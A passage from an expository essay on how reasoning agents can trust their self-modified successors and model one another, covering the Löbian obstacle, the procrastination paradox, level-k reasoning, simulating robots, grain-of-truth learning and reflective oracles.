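2. If it takes the default, it does no worse than the default.
3. If the system proves that an action is at least as good as the default, then it is.
4. So whatever the successor does, it does no worse than the default.

The agent can prove steps 1 and 2, but it gets stuck at step 3. Write G(a) for "action a is at least as good as the default". Step 3 is then

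□G(a) → G(a), for every action a.

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove this only if it can already prove G(a) for every action a, meaning that nothing the successor could do is worse than the default. That is false in any world where the agent can do harm, so the agent can't complete the argument and rejects a successor that its designers can see is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle.

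The obstacle concerns proofs the agent hasn't seen. If the successor handed over a particular proof, the agent could check it and accept its conclusion. The agent could also approve a successor whose every action it had worked out in advance, but then it would have little reason to build a cleverer successor.

A successor whose system proves everything the agent's own system proves, and more, is no easier to trust, because trusting all its conclusions includes trusting the agent's own. The problem arises even if the agent doesn't rewrite itself, since Fallenstein and Soares's model treats leaving the program alone as the case where the successor is identical.

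They argue that the obstacle also affects Gödel machines, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for programs that rewrite themselves once they have proved that the rewrite is an improvement. A Gödel machine stays as it is by default, which causes a second problem. It has to prove that rewriting itself is better than staying the same, but it can't prove that its own proof system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could "prove" that any action was good, and might by luck approve the best one available. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any change would be an improvement.

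### The button nobody presses

Adding step 3 to the system as an axiom, so that the agent can trust its successors, makes the system inconsistent by Gödel's theorem, because the system could then prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Soares show the problem with an example that doesn't use Gödel's theorem.

An agent's only goal is that somebody should press a certain button at some time, and it doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation the next day, with the same program. The agent reasons as follows:

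1. Suppose I don't press the button today.
2. Tomorrow I will either press it, or find a proof that it will get pressed even if I wait.
3. If I find such a proof, I can trust it, so the button will get pressed.
4. Either way, the button will get pressed, so I can leave it today.

The next day the agent repeats the argument and again leaves the button unpressed. It does this every day, so it never presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox. Each day's decision depends on the next day's reasoning, and because there is no last day, nothing justifies the decisions as a whole.

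A deadline would end the chain. If the agent had to press the button by the tenth day, it could not put it off on that day, because it would have no later reasoning to rely on. On the ninth day, it would then be justified in trusting its reasoning on the tenth. Many of the goals we would give an agent have deadlines, but some, such as never causing a disaster, have to hold indefinitely.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent using ordinary set theory, without the extra axiom, can't prove that its future self will press the button. It therefore presses the button at once, which is the right thing to do. Oddly, the same lack of trust that makes the agent reject safe successors keeps it from procrastinating, so a good solution has to let it accept safe successors without making it procrastinate again.

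### Trust at a price

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed the simplest partial solution in 2013. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ together with axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. No system in this series can prove that whatever it proves is true, but each one after T₀ can prove this about the system before it. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that a successor using T₆ is safe, and that successor can approve one that uses T₅.

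This avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem, but every successor has to reason with a weaker system than its predecessor. After seven rewrites the agent has only T₀ left and can't use the argument again. On the other hand, it can put off pressing the button at most seven times.

Ideally, the series would go up instead, with each system trusting the next. Fallenstein showed in 2013 that such an endless series exists, with every system proving only truths. The trust covers only statements that a claim holds at every time t, where a computer could check the claim for any particular t. An example of such a claim is "up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world". Fallenstein and Soares sketch how an agent could use the series to compare total rewards over time, if later rewards count for less and a computer could calculate all the quantities. Such an agent could justify any number of rewrites.

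Procrastination is not a danger here, because no agent in the series can prove that the button will get pressed unless that is true. They therefore can't all rely on such proofs and leave it unpressed for ever. The restriction on the sentences is a drawback, though, and so is the requirement that the agent be able to define its expected rewards exactly in mathematical terms. Fallenstein and Soares consider formal logic a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but defend it as a natural tool for reasoning about programs, including the agent's own. They describe finding a fully satisfactory solution as an open problem.

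*Working through a small tiling result* gets further by having its agent prove only that there will be safety proofs in the future, rather than that its successor will be safe. The agent can establish this from its successor's program, as in step 1 of the designers' argument, without needing step 3. If the agent's designers trust the system, they can infer from the existence of a safety proof that the successor will be safe, but the agent has no proof that it will be. The post describes the idea as old and probably brittle.

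*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agents in game theory and computer science rely on, become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. It offers two replacement logics in which the proof of Löb's theorem fails.

### Trust without proof

Löb's theorem is about proof, and people trust their future selves without proving anything. Perhaps an agent that reasons with probabilities can do the same. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers an estimator that revises its guesses about a quantity as it reads arguments. Such an estimator would trust itself if learning that a good argument for a large value existed moved its guess as much as reading the argument would. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but nobody has yet built the estimator, so it is hard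 to tell whether something else rules it out.

Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't automatically avoid the procrastination paradox. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities, partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares report that this system has the paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

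In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use a different definition, under which an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance. They say that a set of properties "tiles", like identical tiles repeating across a floor, if those properties give an agent no motive to change them. *Seeking Collaborators*, which describes the same research programme, names self-trust as the main obstacle to such results.

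The agents in *Understanding Trust* follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. It tells you to do whatever you would have wanted to commit yourself to in advance. Suppose Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth

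½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = 45 dollars,

so you would like to make one. After the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, and most decision theories recommend refusing. An agent that followed one of them would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss, whereas an updateless agent already pays.

Demski and colleagues first consider an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. They assume that the environment rewards only what the agent does, not how it thinks. Any plan that involves rewriting itself is then worth the same as a plan with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation determines every response and no version of the agent has to trust another.

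Their second agent chooses its response to each situation separately, which can give it a reason to distrust itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button on two occasions, and on the second it doesn't remember the first. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to pressing red on the other occasion, the expected payoff in dollars is 5q for red and 10(1 − q) for green. It will therefore press red whenever q is above two thirds, even though pressing green both times pays more. Such an agent would benefit from rewriting itself to always press green.

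Demski and colleagues prove that the second agent also has no motive to rewrite itself if it has no coordination problems like this one and meets some other conditions. One of these is that each rewrite can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent needs to know only that its later self will choose by the same rule, not what it will choose, which is closer to trust in the ordinary sense.

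The weak point, as they acknowledge, is the assumption that the agent values its later choice at least as highly as it would if it knew which action was best. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also needs probabilities about the agent's own probabilities, which can lead to further paradoxes.

A later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, and the other conditions hold exactly, its preference for rewriting itself is at most ε. The note then describes a learning agent whose average error shrinks to zero over time. This requires either assuming that the agent's choices in different situations are independent or settling for less than the best policy. Otherwise the agent has to explore, which brings back the problem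 of the security guard. An average error that shrinks to zero can also still include occasional large errors, and a single bad rewrite may be permanent.

Even a perfect result of this kind would show only that the agent is content with itself. The agent that never presses its button is content too, because every day it approves of leaving the press to an identical successor. *pitfalls of building udt agents* gives the usual argument for building updateless agents, which is that other agents would want to turn into them, and then raises the case where Omega keeps coming back to demand another $10 for the same toss. An agent that honours every commitment it would have wanted to make may have no wish to change, but that doesn't settle whether we should want to build it.

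Engineers have built coding agents that rewrite their own programs without proving anything about the result. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe systems that build a tree of modified versions and tend to extend the ones that score best on a programming benchmark. They find that a version's score is a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve. They instead judge a version by its line of descendants, and offer this as an approximation to Schmidhuber's machine. This relies on a track record instead of a proof, and the record can show that the descendants write better code but not whether they would still press the button.

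## What happens when two planners simulate each other?

A planner that checks whether its successor is safe has to predict an agent that will act later. Two planners that act at the same moment have a harder task, because each needs the other's decision before it can make its own. The obvious method is to simulate the other planner and then choose the best response:

```
def act(me, other):
    prediction = act(other, me)
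    return best_response(me, prediction)
```

Suppose A and B both run this program.

1. To find `act(A, B)`, A first needs `act(B, A)`, which is what B will do.
2. To find `act(B, A)`, the simulated B first needs `act(A, B)`.
3. That is the question A began with, so the program goes back to step 1, one simulation deeper.

No simulation ever finishes, so neither planner gets to compare its own actions. On a real computer, the program crashes when the unfinished simulations fill the memory. A faster computer would only crash sooner. Neither planner can finish because each would have to run longer than the other, like Lewis and Richardson's predictor and chooser.

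Two planners will never finish if each waits for a complete simulation of the other, even if they have different goals and different programs. If one planner merely follows a timetable, the other can simulate it and finish. A chess program can also model an opponent that is modelling it, because the players move in turn. Each simulated decision comes one move later in the game, so the chain ends when the game does, or earlier if the programmer limits how far ahead the program looks.

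### Stopping at a fixed depth

The usual cure is bounded-depth reasoning, in which the planner counts the levels and stops at a set number:

```
def act(me, other, level):
    if level == 0:
        return default_action(me)
    prediction = act(other, me, level - 1)
    return best_response(me, prediction)
```

In what economists call level-k reasoning, a level-0 planner doesn't model anybody, a level-1 planner responds to a level-0 planner, a level-2 planner responds to a level-1 planner, and so on. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, describe the same procedure in AI, where the bottom level is often a guess that gives every action the same probability. They point out that each planner then assumes it reasons more deeply than the other.

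In the 1960s the game theorist John Harsanyi handled the regress differently, by assuming that the players' private information comes from a probability distribution that is common knowledge, which makes it possible to solve the game as a whole. Albrecht and Stone consider this impractical for a robot that has to deal with strangers.

Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee's recursive modelling method, from the 1990s, adds uncertainty about what the other planner is like. Suppose A believes B is in a hurry with probability 0.7 and patient with probability 0.3. A predicts what each kind of B would do, which includes predicting what each would expect A to do, and weights the two predictions by their probabilities. A can be unsure of B's recursion depth as well as B's goals. When B acts, A revises these probabilities and its estimate of what B now believes about A.

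Gmytrasiewicz later worked with Prashant Doshi on interactive POMDPs, which apply the idea to long sequences of decisions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world directly. It keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after each observation, and uses them to choose its actions. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) extends the probabilities to cover the other agents' preferences, abilities and beliefs. Those beliefs may be about the first agent's beliefs, so the nesting can go on for ever. The framework therefore also has a finite version that a computer can approximate.

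*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) sets out the finite version level by level. Let S be the set of physical states, and let M(j, l − 1) be the set of models of agent j at level l − 1. The states that agent i has to consider are

at level 0: S
at level l: S × M(j, l − 1).

At level 0, agent i has beliefs only about the physical world and treats agent j's behaviour as noise. At level 1, each state pairs a physical state with a level-0 model of j. At level 2, the model of j contains j's beliefs about i, and so on. Each level's definition refers only to lower levels, so the recursion always ends at level 0.

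### Two thirds of the average

A well-known game shows the problem with this solution. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Somebody who doesn't think about the other players might pick 50, the middle of the range. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks two thirds of it. A level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

| Level | Average the player expects | Guess |
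|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |

If all the players are copies of one level-2 planner, each expects an average of 33.3, but they all pick 22.2, so that is the average. Level-3 copies expect 22.2 and get 14.8. At every level from 1 upwards, the planner expects an average 1.5 times the true one. Raising the planner's level doesn't fix this, because its copies' level rises too. Nor can the planner assume that the others are at its own level, because a level-2 planner would then have to work out what a level-2 planner does before it could choose, which brings back the loop.

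The only consistent prediction is 0, because two thirds of 0 is 0. The levels approach this fixed point without reaching it, much as the newspaper's repeated corrections approached the right turnout forecast.

Zero is a poor guess against people. *Mindgames* (Dayan, 2023) describes a contest in the *Financial Times* with about 1,500 entries. Guesses peaked at 33 and 22, with some others close to 0 and a few at 100. The average was about 19 and the winning number 13. In a German newspaper's contest, the average was about 22 and the winning number about 14. A level-3 player would have come close in both. Dayan takes the separate peaks as evidence that people reason in discrete steps, modelling others as thinking one step less than they do. That seems right, but the peaks don't show how many steps people are capable of. Someone who could easily reason their way to 0 might still pick 22 because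 they expect most of the others to stop at 33.

### Two people, two bars and no phone

A planner can be wrong about its copy's level and still correctly predict what the copy will do. In *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (Tolpin and Dobkin, 2021), Bob and Alice want to meet, but Bob has left his phone at home. Out of habit, each goes to the first of two bars 55% of the time. If Alice expects Bob to follow his habit, she is most likely to meet him if she always goes to the first bar. A level-2 Bob expects this and goes there too, as does everybody at higher levels. So when both are at the same level, and that level is 2 or higher, each correctly predicts where the other will go, even though each thinks the other is one level lower.

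The effect of adding levels therefore depends on the game. In the bar game the answer settles after one step, and in the number game it keeps getting closer to 0. At the doorway it alternates forever between waiting and going, so two copies at the same level either both wait or both go and crash.

Researchers have also written the bar story as nested probabilistic programs. A probabilistic program makes random choices, and an inference procedure calculates how likely those choices are given some condition. Alice's program runs inference on Bob's, which runs inference on Alice's. Tolpin and Dobkin note that this recursion can also go on indefinitely, and that earlier authors stopped it at a constant depth.

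They found a different mistake in the earlier programs. In effect, such a program picks a bar for Alice and a bar for Bob at random, keeps only the cases in which they meet, and counts how often Alice was in the first bar:

(0.55 × 0.55) / (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45) ≈ 0.60.

With further levels the figure rises to 65% and then 69%. The program is calculating how likely it is that Alice went to the first bar if she and Bob met, so the rise doesn't show two people gradually coordinating by thinking about each other, although it looks that way. If Alice wants to meet Bob, she should go to the first bar every time, even at level 1.

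The mistake is worse if Alice wants to avoid Bob. She should always go to the second bar, where she would avoid him 55% of the time. Tolpin and Dobkin show that with the shortcut from an earlier model of a chase through city streets, she would go there only 55% of the time and expect to avoid him every time, as if she already knew where he would be. This error would remain even if Bob never thought about Alice, so mutual modelling doesn't cause it.

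### Why an agent may not model itself in a circle

Another approach looks for predictions that are consistent with each other, instead of running one simulation inside another. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) does this with graphs. An influence diagram represents a decision with nodes for chance events, choices and payoffs, and arrows showing which depend on which. In the paper's networks, each block is an influence diagram that represents one way of making the decisions. An arrow from one block to another means that an agent thinks a decision-maker may be using the second block.

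The main example is a baseball game between teams managed by Alice and Bob. Alice can tell a runner to steal a base, and Bob can order a pitch that makes the steal more likely to fail. Experts advise Alice to steal and Bob to order the pitch. Each manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will follow this advice and a 30% chance that the other will choose the best response to the move he or she expects. The second possibility makes the beliefs circular, because Alice's best response depends on Bob's and Bob's depends on hers.

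A simulator would go round this circle for ever. Gal and Pfeffer instead convert the network into a single diagram and solve it for a Nash equilibrium, in which each manager's strategy is a best response to the other's. At least one equilibrium always exists if the managers can randomise. When Bob's team is leading, Alice orders a steal 80% of the time in the equilibrium without the experts, but never in the equilibrium with them.

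Gal and Pfeffer allow circles of this kind but forbid what they call a self-loop, in which the same agent models itself at every step of the circle. Suppose that in block K Alice models herself as deciding by block L, and in block L she models herself as deciding by block K. Write x for the probability that she steals in block K, and y for the probability in block L. Then

x = y and y = x.

Any probability from 0 to 1 satisfies both equations. Alice has passed the decision back and forth without ever comparing the actions. In the converted diagram, each of her beliefs about herself would depend on the other, and the usual rules for calculating probabilities don't work on a diagram with such a cycle.

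The circle between Alice and Bob is different because it includes real choices. Bob's belief about Alice depends on her best response, which depends on her payoffs. Gal and Pfeffer prove that converting a network without self-loops never produces a cycle in the diagram.

They allow some self-models. For example, Alice could expect to follow the experts against her better judgement and plan accordingly. Her model of herself then leads to a block with a definite answer. The method also works in practice, since one of their networks did better than the top programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition.

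### Robots with simulators inside them

Alan Winfield and his colleagues have built small two-wheeled robots, called e-pucks, that predict their own and one another's actions by simulation. Each modelling robot has what Winfield calls a consequence engine. According to Winfield and Blackmore's *Experiments in artificial culture* (2022), the engine contains a model of the surroundings, a model of the robot's body and an exact copy of its controller. It simulates each possible next action and evaluates the results for the robot and others nearby. Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014) compares the robot to one of Dennett's Popperian creatures, and describes the engine as a governor that rules out bad actions but leaves the controller to choose among the rest.

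In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014), the engine runs every half second on a laptop connected to the robot by Wi-Fi. The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so it can simulate 300 seconds in each cycle, enough to follow about 30 actions for 10 seconds each.

These simulations don't loop, because the simulator contains a copy of the controller but not of the consequence engine. In each simulation, the robot sticks to one action throughout, although the real robot reconsiders every half second. In the experiments below, the robot treats the others as simple machines that keep going in the same direction unless they have to avoid an obstacle, so it is in effect a level-1 planner in a world of level-0 robots.

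Treating other agents as simple works well when they really are simple. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018), a robot that modelled the others had to get down a corridor where five simple robots were moving. The experimenters compared it with a robot that only avoided obstacles at close range, with 54 runs of each on real robots and 88 in simulation. In the real-robot runs, the modelling robot had another robot within 22 centimetres 2.0% of the time, compared with 25.2% for the robot without a model. However, it travelled 37% further and took 61% longer.

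Two robots that both have an engine can get in each other's way. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) had two of them approach each other like pedestrians on a pavement. They passed without trouble in four of five runs. In the other, each predicted that the other would go straight on, so both turned into the same path at the same moment. They did a short "dance" before getting past. Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018) reports dances in 10–20% of simulated trials, including one that lasted until each robot's fifth turn. The researchers didn't yet know what ended it.

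The dance happens because the robots model each other. Each is a level-1 planner that takes the other for level 0, the same mistake as in the number game. Usually a small difference in their starting directions makes one turn first, and the other then sees a robot that has already turned.

Winfield and colleagues' rescue experiment looks similar but has a different cause. A modelling robot was on its way to a goal when a simple robot, standing in for a human, headed for a virtual hole in the floor. The modelling robot left its route and intercepted the simple robot in every run. The experimenters then sent two simple robots towards the hole from equal distances. The modelling robot saved at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. In one run that the paper describes, it tried to rescue both and reached neither in time.

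In a later version with humanoid NAO robots, the rescuer set off towards one robot and then switched to the other in three trials out of five. Winfield calls the rescuer "pathologically indecisive" and partly attributes this to the engine, which re-evaluates the situation about once a second and may choose a new action each time. The experimenters hadn't given the rescuer any rule for choosing which robot to save first.

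The robots in danger had no internal models, so the rescuer's dithering did not come from two planners predicting each other. Like Buridan's ass, the rescuer had to choose between two similar options, but it could also change its choice after it started moving. Two falling rocks could have caused the same dithering. A rule that made the robot finish one rescue before considering another would probably prevent it, but would not stop the dance. In the e-puck runs, small chance differences in when and where the robots started sometimes helped by making one danger appear first, and the rescuer went to that one.

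Looking too far ahead causes another failure, even without mutual modelling. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* points out that over a long enough period almost every action leads to a dangerous encounter, so a robot that simulated the distant future would rule out every action and stand still.

### What another level costs

Winfield's pedestrians might dance less if each could simulate the other's consequence engine, but for the e-pucks this would take much more computation. In a 10-second simulation, the other robot would make 20 decisions, one every half second. Each decision would require 30 simulations of its own, so each top-level simulation would require 600 more. A decision that now takes half a second would take five minutes. Adding another level with the same numbers would increase that to 50 hours.

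Planners can reduce the amount of simulation they do. The corridor robot needed only about nine simulations per step because it ignored everything outside a certain area around it, and Albrecht and Stone describe a method that skips branches unlikely to affect the final choice. But uncertainty about the other planner increases the computation. If there are three possible models at each level, a planner with four levels has 3⁴ = 81 chains of models to consider. Limiting the depth of reasoning guarantees that the planner will eventually finish, but it may still take too long.

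Stopping early also has a drawback, because a planner can't foresee tricks that require one more level of modeling than it uses. Dayan describes a simulated shop in which a buyer takes either an apple or an orange for free while the seller watches, and the seller then sets prices for a second round. A buyer who prefers oranges but doesn't model the seller will walk a long way for one, and the seller then charges more for oranges. A buyer with the same preference who does model the seller takes a nearby apple, which hides his preference. A seller who models this second buyer learns nothing from his choice, so it doesn't affect the prices. Further levels make almost no difference, so a planner in this shop loses little by stopping there.

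Depth can also be a disadvantage if the other player is simpler than expected. In another of Dayan's simulations, a sender repeatedly offers to split some money, and neither player gets anything if the receiver refuses. The receiver knows that some senders make offers at random. Refusing works against a simple sender, who responds by offering more, but is pointless against a random one. A cleverer sender therefore opens with a generous offer in order to seem random, and the receiver then accepts poor offers for the rest of the game. A receiver one level higher knows about this trick and expects the clever sender to ignore refusals to keep up the act, so it accepts any offer. When it meets a simple sender, who would have raised the offer after a refusal, it earns less than a receiver with fewer levels.

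Dayan's group also found a way to protect the less sophisticated receiver without adding a level. Random offers should average about half the money. If the average falls well below that, the receiver can conclude that the sender isn't random, even if it has no idea what the sender is doing. It can then refuse to cooperate from then on. A sender that knows this has a reason to keep its offers fair.

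## Can planners of the same kind model one another accurately?

Planners that stop at a fixed level often misjudge their own copies. A planner could instead start out uncertain about the other player and learn by watching it. In the standard Bayesian version, the planner lists the strategies the other player might use and gives each a starting probability, called its prior. After every round, it raises the probability of the strategies that predicted the move well and lowers the probability of the rest. It then takes the action with the highest expected payoff under its current beliefs.

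### A grain of truth

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players can come to model one another accurately in games that they repeat endlessly together, if each player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to what the others will really do. This condition is called the grain of truth. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that players who meet the condition and act on their beliefs eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium.

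A tiny grain is enough. Suppose the other player's true strategy has a prior probability of 1/1000. Then, for any sequence of moves,

(probability the learner gave the sequence) ≥ 1/1000 × (probability the true strategy gave it).

If the true strategy is deterministic, it gave the actual sequence of moves a probability of 1, so the probability the learner gives that sequence can never fall below 1/1000. This probability halves each time the learner gives the actual next move only a 50% chance. Ten halvings would take it to 1/1024, so the learner can be this unsure at most nine times in the whole game.

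It is much harder to find a list of strategies that meets the condition for every player at once. Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Every strategy on their list cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One has no set round, so it never defects first. If each player expects the other to use a strategy from this list, each one's best response is also on it. After any defection the other player will defect forever, so the best reply is to do the same. Before that, a player only has to decide when, if ever, to stop cooperating, and the list includes a strategy for each choice.

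Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best strategy may no longer be on the list. For instance, after both players have defected, it may be worth cooperating once in case the other player is using tit for tat and will cooperate in return, but no strategy on the list does that.

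*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing strategy may not be enough. The addition changes the other player's beliefs, and so its best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Adding that response changes the first player's best response, and so on. The players need a list that is a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best responses to beliefs about the list itself.

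Listing every possible strategy doesn't work, because there are uncountably many and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many. Listing every computable strategy fails for a different reason. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player is a deterministic learning program whose list contains every computable strategy. The second player could run a copy of that program and always show the opposite of what it shows. This strategy is computable, so the learner should come to predict it and win, but it loses every round. Therefore, no computer program can list every computable strategy and learn to predict whichever one its opponent uses.

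AIXI has the same problem. Hutter introduced this model in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Its list contains environments rather than strategies, and it gives an environment ν a prior weight of

2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces ν. Ten extra bits reduce the weight about a thousandfold. AIXI then chooses the action that leads to the highest expected total reward. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents it as the first complete theory of AI, which reduces the conceptual problems to computational ones. That is a fair description when AIXI is alone. But no environment on its list contains a second AIXI, just as none contains AIXI itself, so nothing guarantees that the two will learn to predict each other.

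### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that the difficulty isn't only about computers. Wyeth and colleagues summarise his result as a conflict between four conditions on a set of strategies, which holds for many repeated games, including matching pennies:

1. Each player learns to predict the others.
2. The set still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
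3. For every strategy in the set that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic one that only ever makes moves the first was reasonably likely to make.
4. Each player always has a response in the set that is nearly the best possible.

The reason is roughly the one that ruled out the computable learner. The third and fourth conditions imply that the set contains a good deterministic strategy for the first player. The second implies that the set also contains the strategy that beats the first player every time. The first player should learn to predict that strategy, but then it would stop losing, which is a contradiction.

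Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. A rational player in matching pennies randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. If each payoff changes slightly, by a random amount from a continuous range, an exact tie has probability zero, so the players don't randomise. A player that learned to predict the other would exploit its predictions, and the other would respond. Foster and Young concluded that the players almost certainly never learn to predict each other.

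### An oracle that may toss a coin

The way round Nachbar's result is to give up the third condition and let some strategies randomise with no deterministic substitute. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, supplied the tool. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program may be able to answer. Theirs takes a program M and a number p, and answers the question "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" M can toss coins, and it can also consult the same oracle, even about itself. If M is sure to finish with an output of 0 or 1, the rules are:

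| Probability that M outputs 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| more than p | always yes |
| less than p | always no |
| exactly p | yes or no, with any probability |

The counterpredictive program queries an oracle on whether the program is more than 50% likely to output 1. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

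- If 1 − q were more than ½, the oracle would always answer yes. Then q would be 1 and 1 − q would be 0.
- If 1 − q were less than ½, the oracle would always answer no. Then q would be 0 and 1 − q would be 1.
- So 1 − q is exactly ½, and so is q.

The oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, and the program does the opposite of the answer, so it outputs 1 with probability ½. This is not a mistake, because the oracle may give either answer when the probability is exactly ½. Ismael's box had no correct prediction because P had to be 0 or 1, and the only solution to P = 1 − P is ½. If the program asks about 0.7 instead of ½, the oracle answers yes with probability 0.3, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

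The coin toss at the boundary guarantees a solution. Without the third rule, a graph of the oracle's probability of answering yes against the program's probability of outputting 1 would stay at 0 until p and then jump to 1. A jump like this can leave no fixed point, as with public forecasts of turnout. Allowing every probability at p fills the gap with a vertical line. The program's own behaviour is another line, which slopes from one corner of the graph to the opposite one, so the two lines must now meet. Fallenstein and colleagues use a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers graphs with vertical stretches, to prove the general result that one oracle can answer all questions about all programs consistently.

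Fallenstein and colleagues also extend the rules to programs that may run forever. The oracle can count the probability that a program never halts towards either output. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use reflective oracles in general to solve the halting problem, because the random answers give too little information.

### Matching pennies and the doorway again

A planner can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anyone. It writes a small program E that outputs 1 with probability

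½ × (payoff of action 1 − payoff of action 0 + 1),

where the payoffs lie between 0 and 1. This is more than ½ exactly when action 1 is better on average. The planner asks the oracle whether it is more than ½, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. E may run the other player's program to find the payoffs, but that program also just asks the oracle one question and stops, so there is no regress.

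In matching pennies, let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads, and let a win be worth 1. For the first player, heads is worth b and tails is worth 1 − b, so its E outputs 1 with probability b. For the second player, heads is worth 1 − a and tails is worth a, so its E outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If b were more than ½, the first player would always show heads. The second would then always show tails, which would make b zero. If b were less than ½, the first player would always show tails and the second would always show heads, which would make b one. So b is ½, and the same reasoning gives a = ½.

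Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it. In their model, the players are ordinary programs inside the world program.

Accurate prediction doesn't always lead to a good result. Suppose the two robots at the doorway use a reflective oracle. They are exact copies, so they ask the oracle the same question and go with the same probability, although each gets its own coin toss. The only consistent probability is 10/118, or about 8.5%, at which going and waiting have the same expected score. In a single encounter, there is about an 84% chance that both robots wait, a 15.5% chance that one goes while the other waits, and a 0.7% chance that they crash. Each robot's estimate of the other is exactly right, but its average score is only about 0.7, compared with at least 8 if they took turns.

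### Learning with an oracle

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build the list of strategies that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs. This list contains every strategy that a program can follow with the help of a given oracle, including all the computable ones. The list is a fixed point because it also contains a suitable mixture of its own strategies and a best response to that mixture. A player can find this best response by using the oracle to compare its actions.

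Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 authors, write that the earlier work did not fully state or prove the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They prove it for all computable games that repeat endlessly, if each player knows its own payoffs and sees what the others do. For any margin of error, the players almost certainly reach a time after which their play stays close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up showing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise, since some deterministic choice is always at least as good. The randomness comes from the oracle, whose output is random when two actions are tied.

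The result avoids Nachbar's conflict because the list does not satisfy his third condition. Wyeth and colleagues give an example of a strategy with no deterministic substitute. All the programs are numbered, and in round t the strategy queries the oracle about what program t would do, then does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy on the list is one of these programs, so this strategy differs from it in some round.

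They reply to Foster and Young that the oracle can count programs that never finish in whatever way makes the values of heads and tails exactly equal. They also exclude payoffs altered by arbitrary real numbers. The two results are therefore compatible, and Foster and Young's theorem still holds for the games it describes.

If the players don't know what game they are in, a grain of truth isn't enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players don't realise they are playing matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by changing its strategy. But each has a prior that makes it almost certain that changing would leave it with no reward forever, so neither tries. Both correctly predict the results of their current strategies but are badly wrong about the alternatives.

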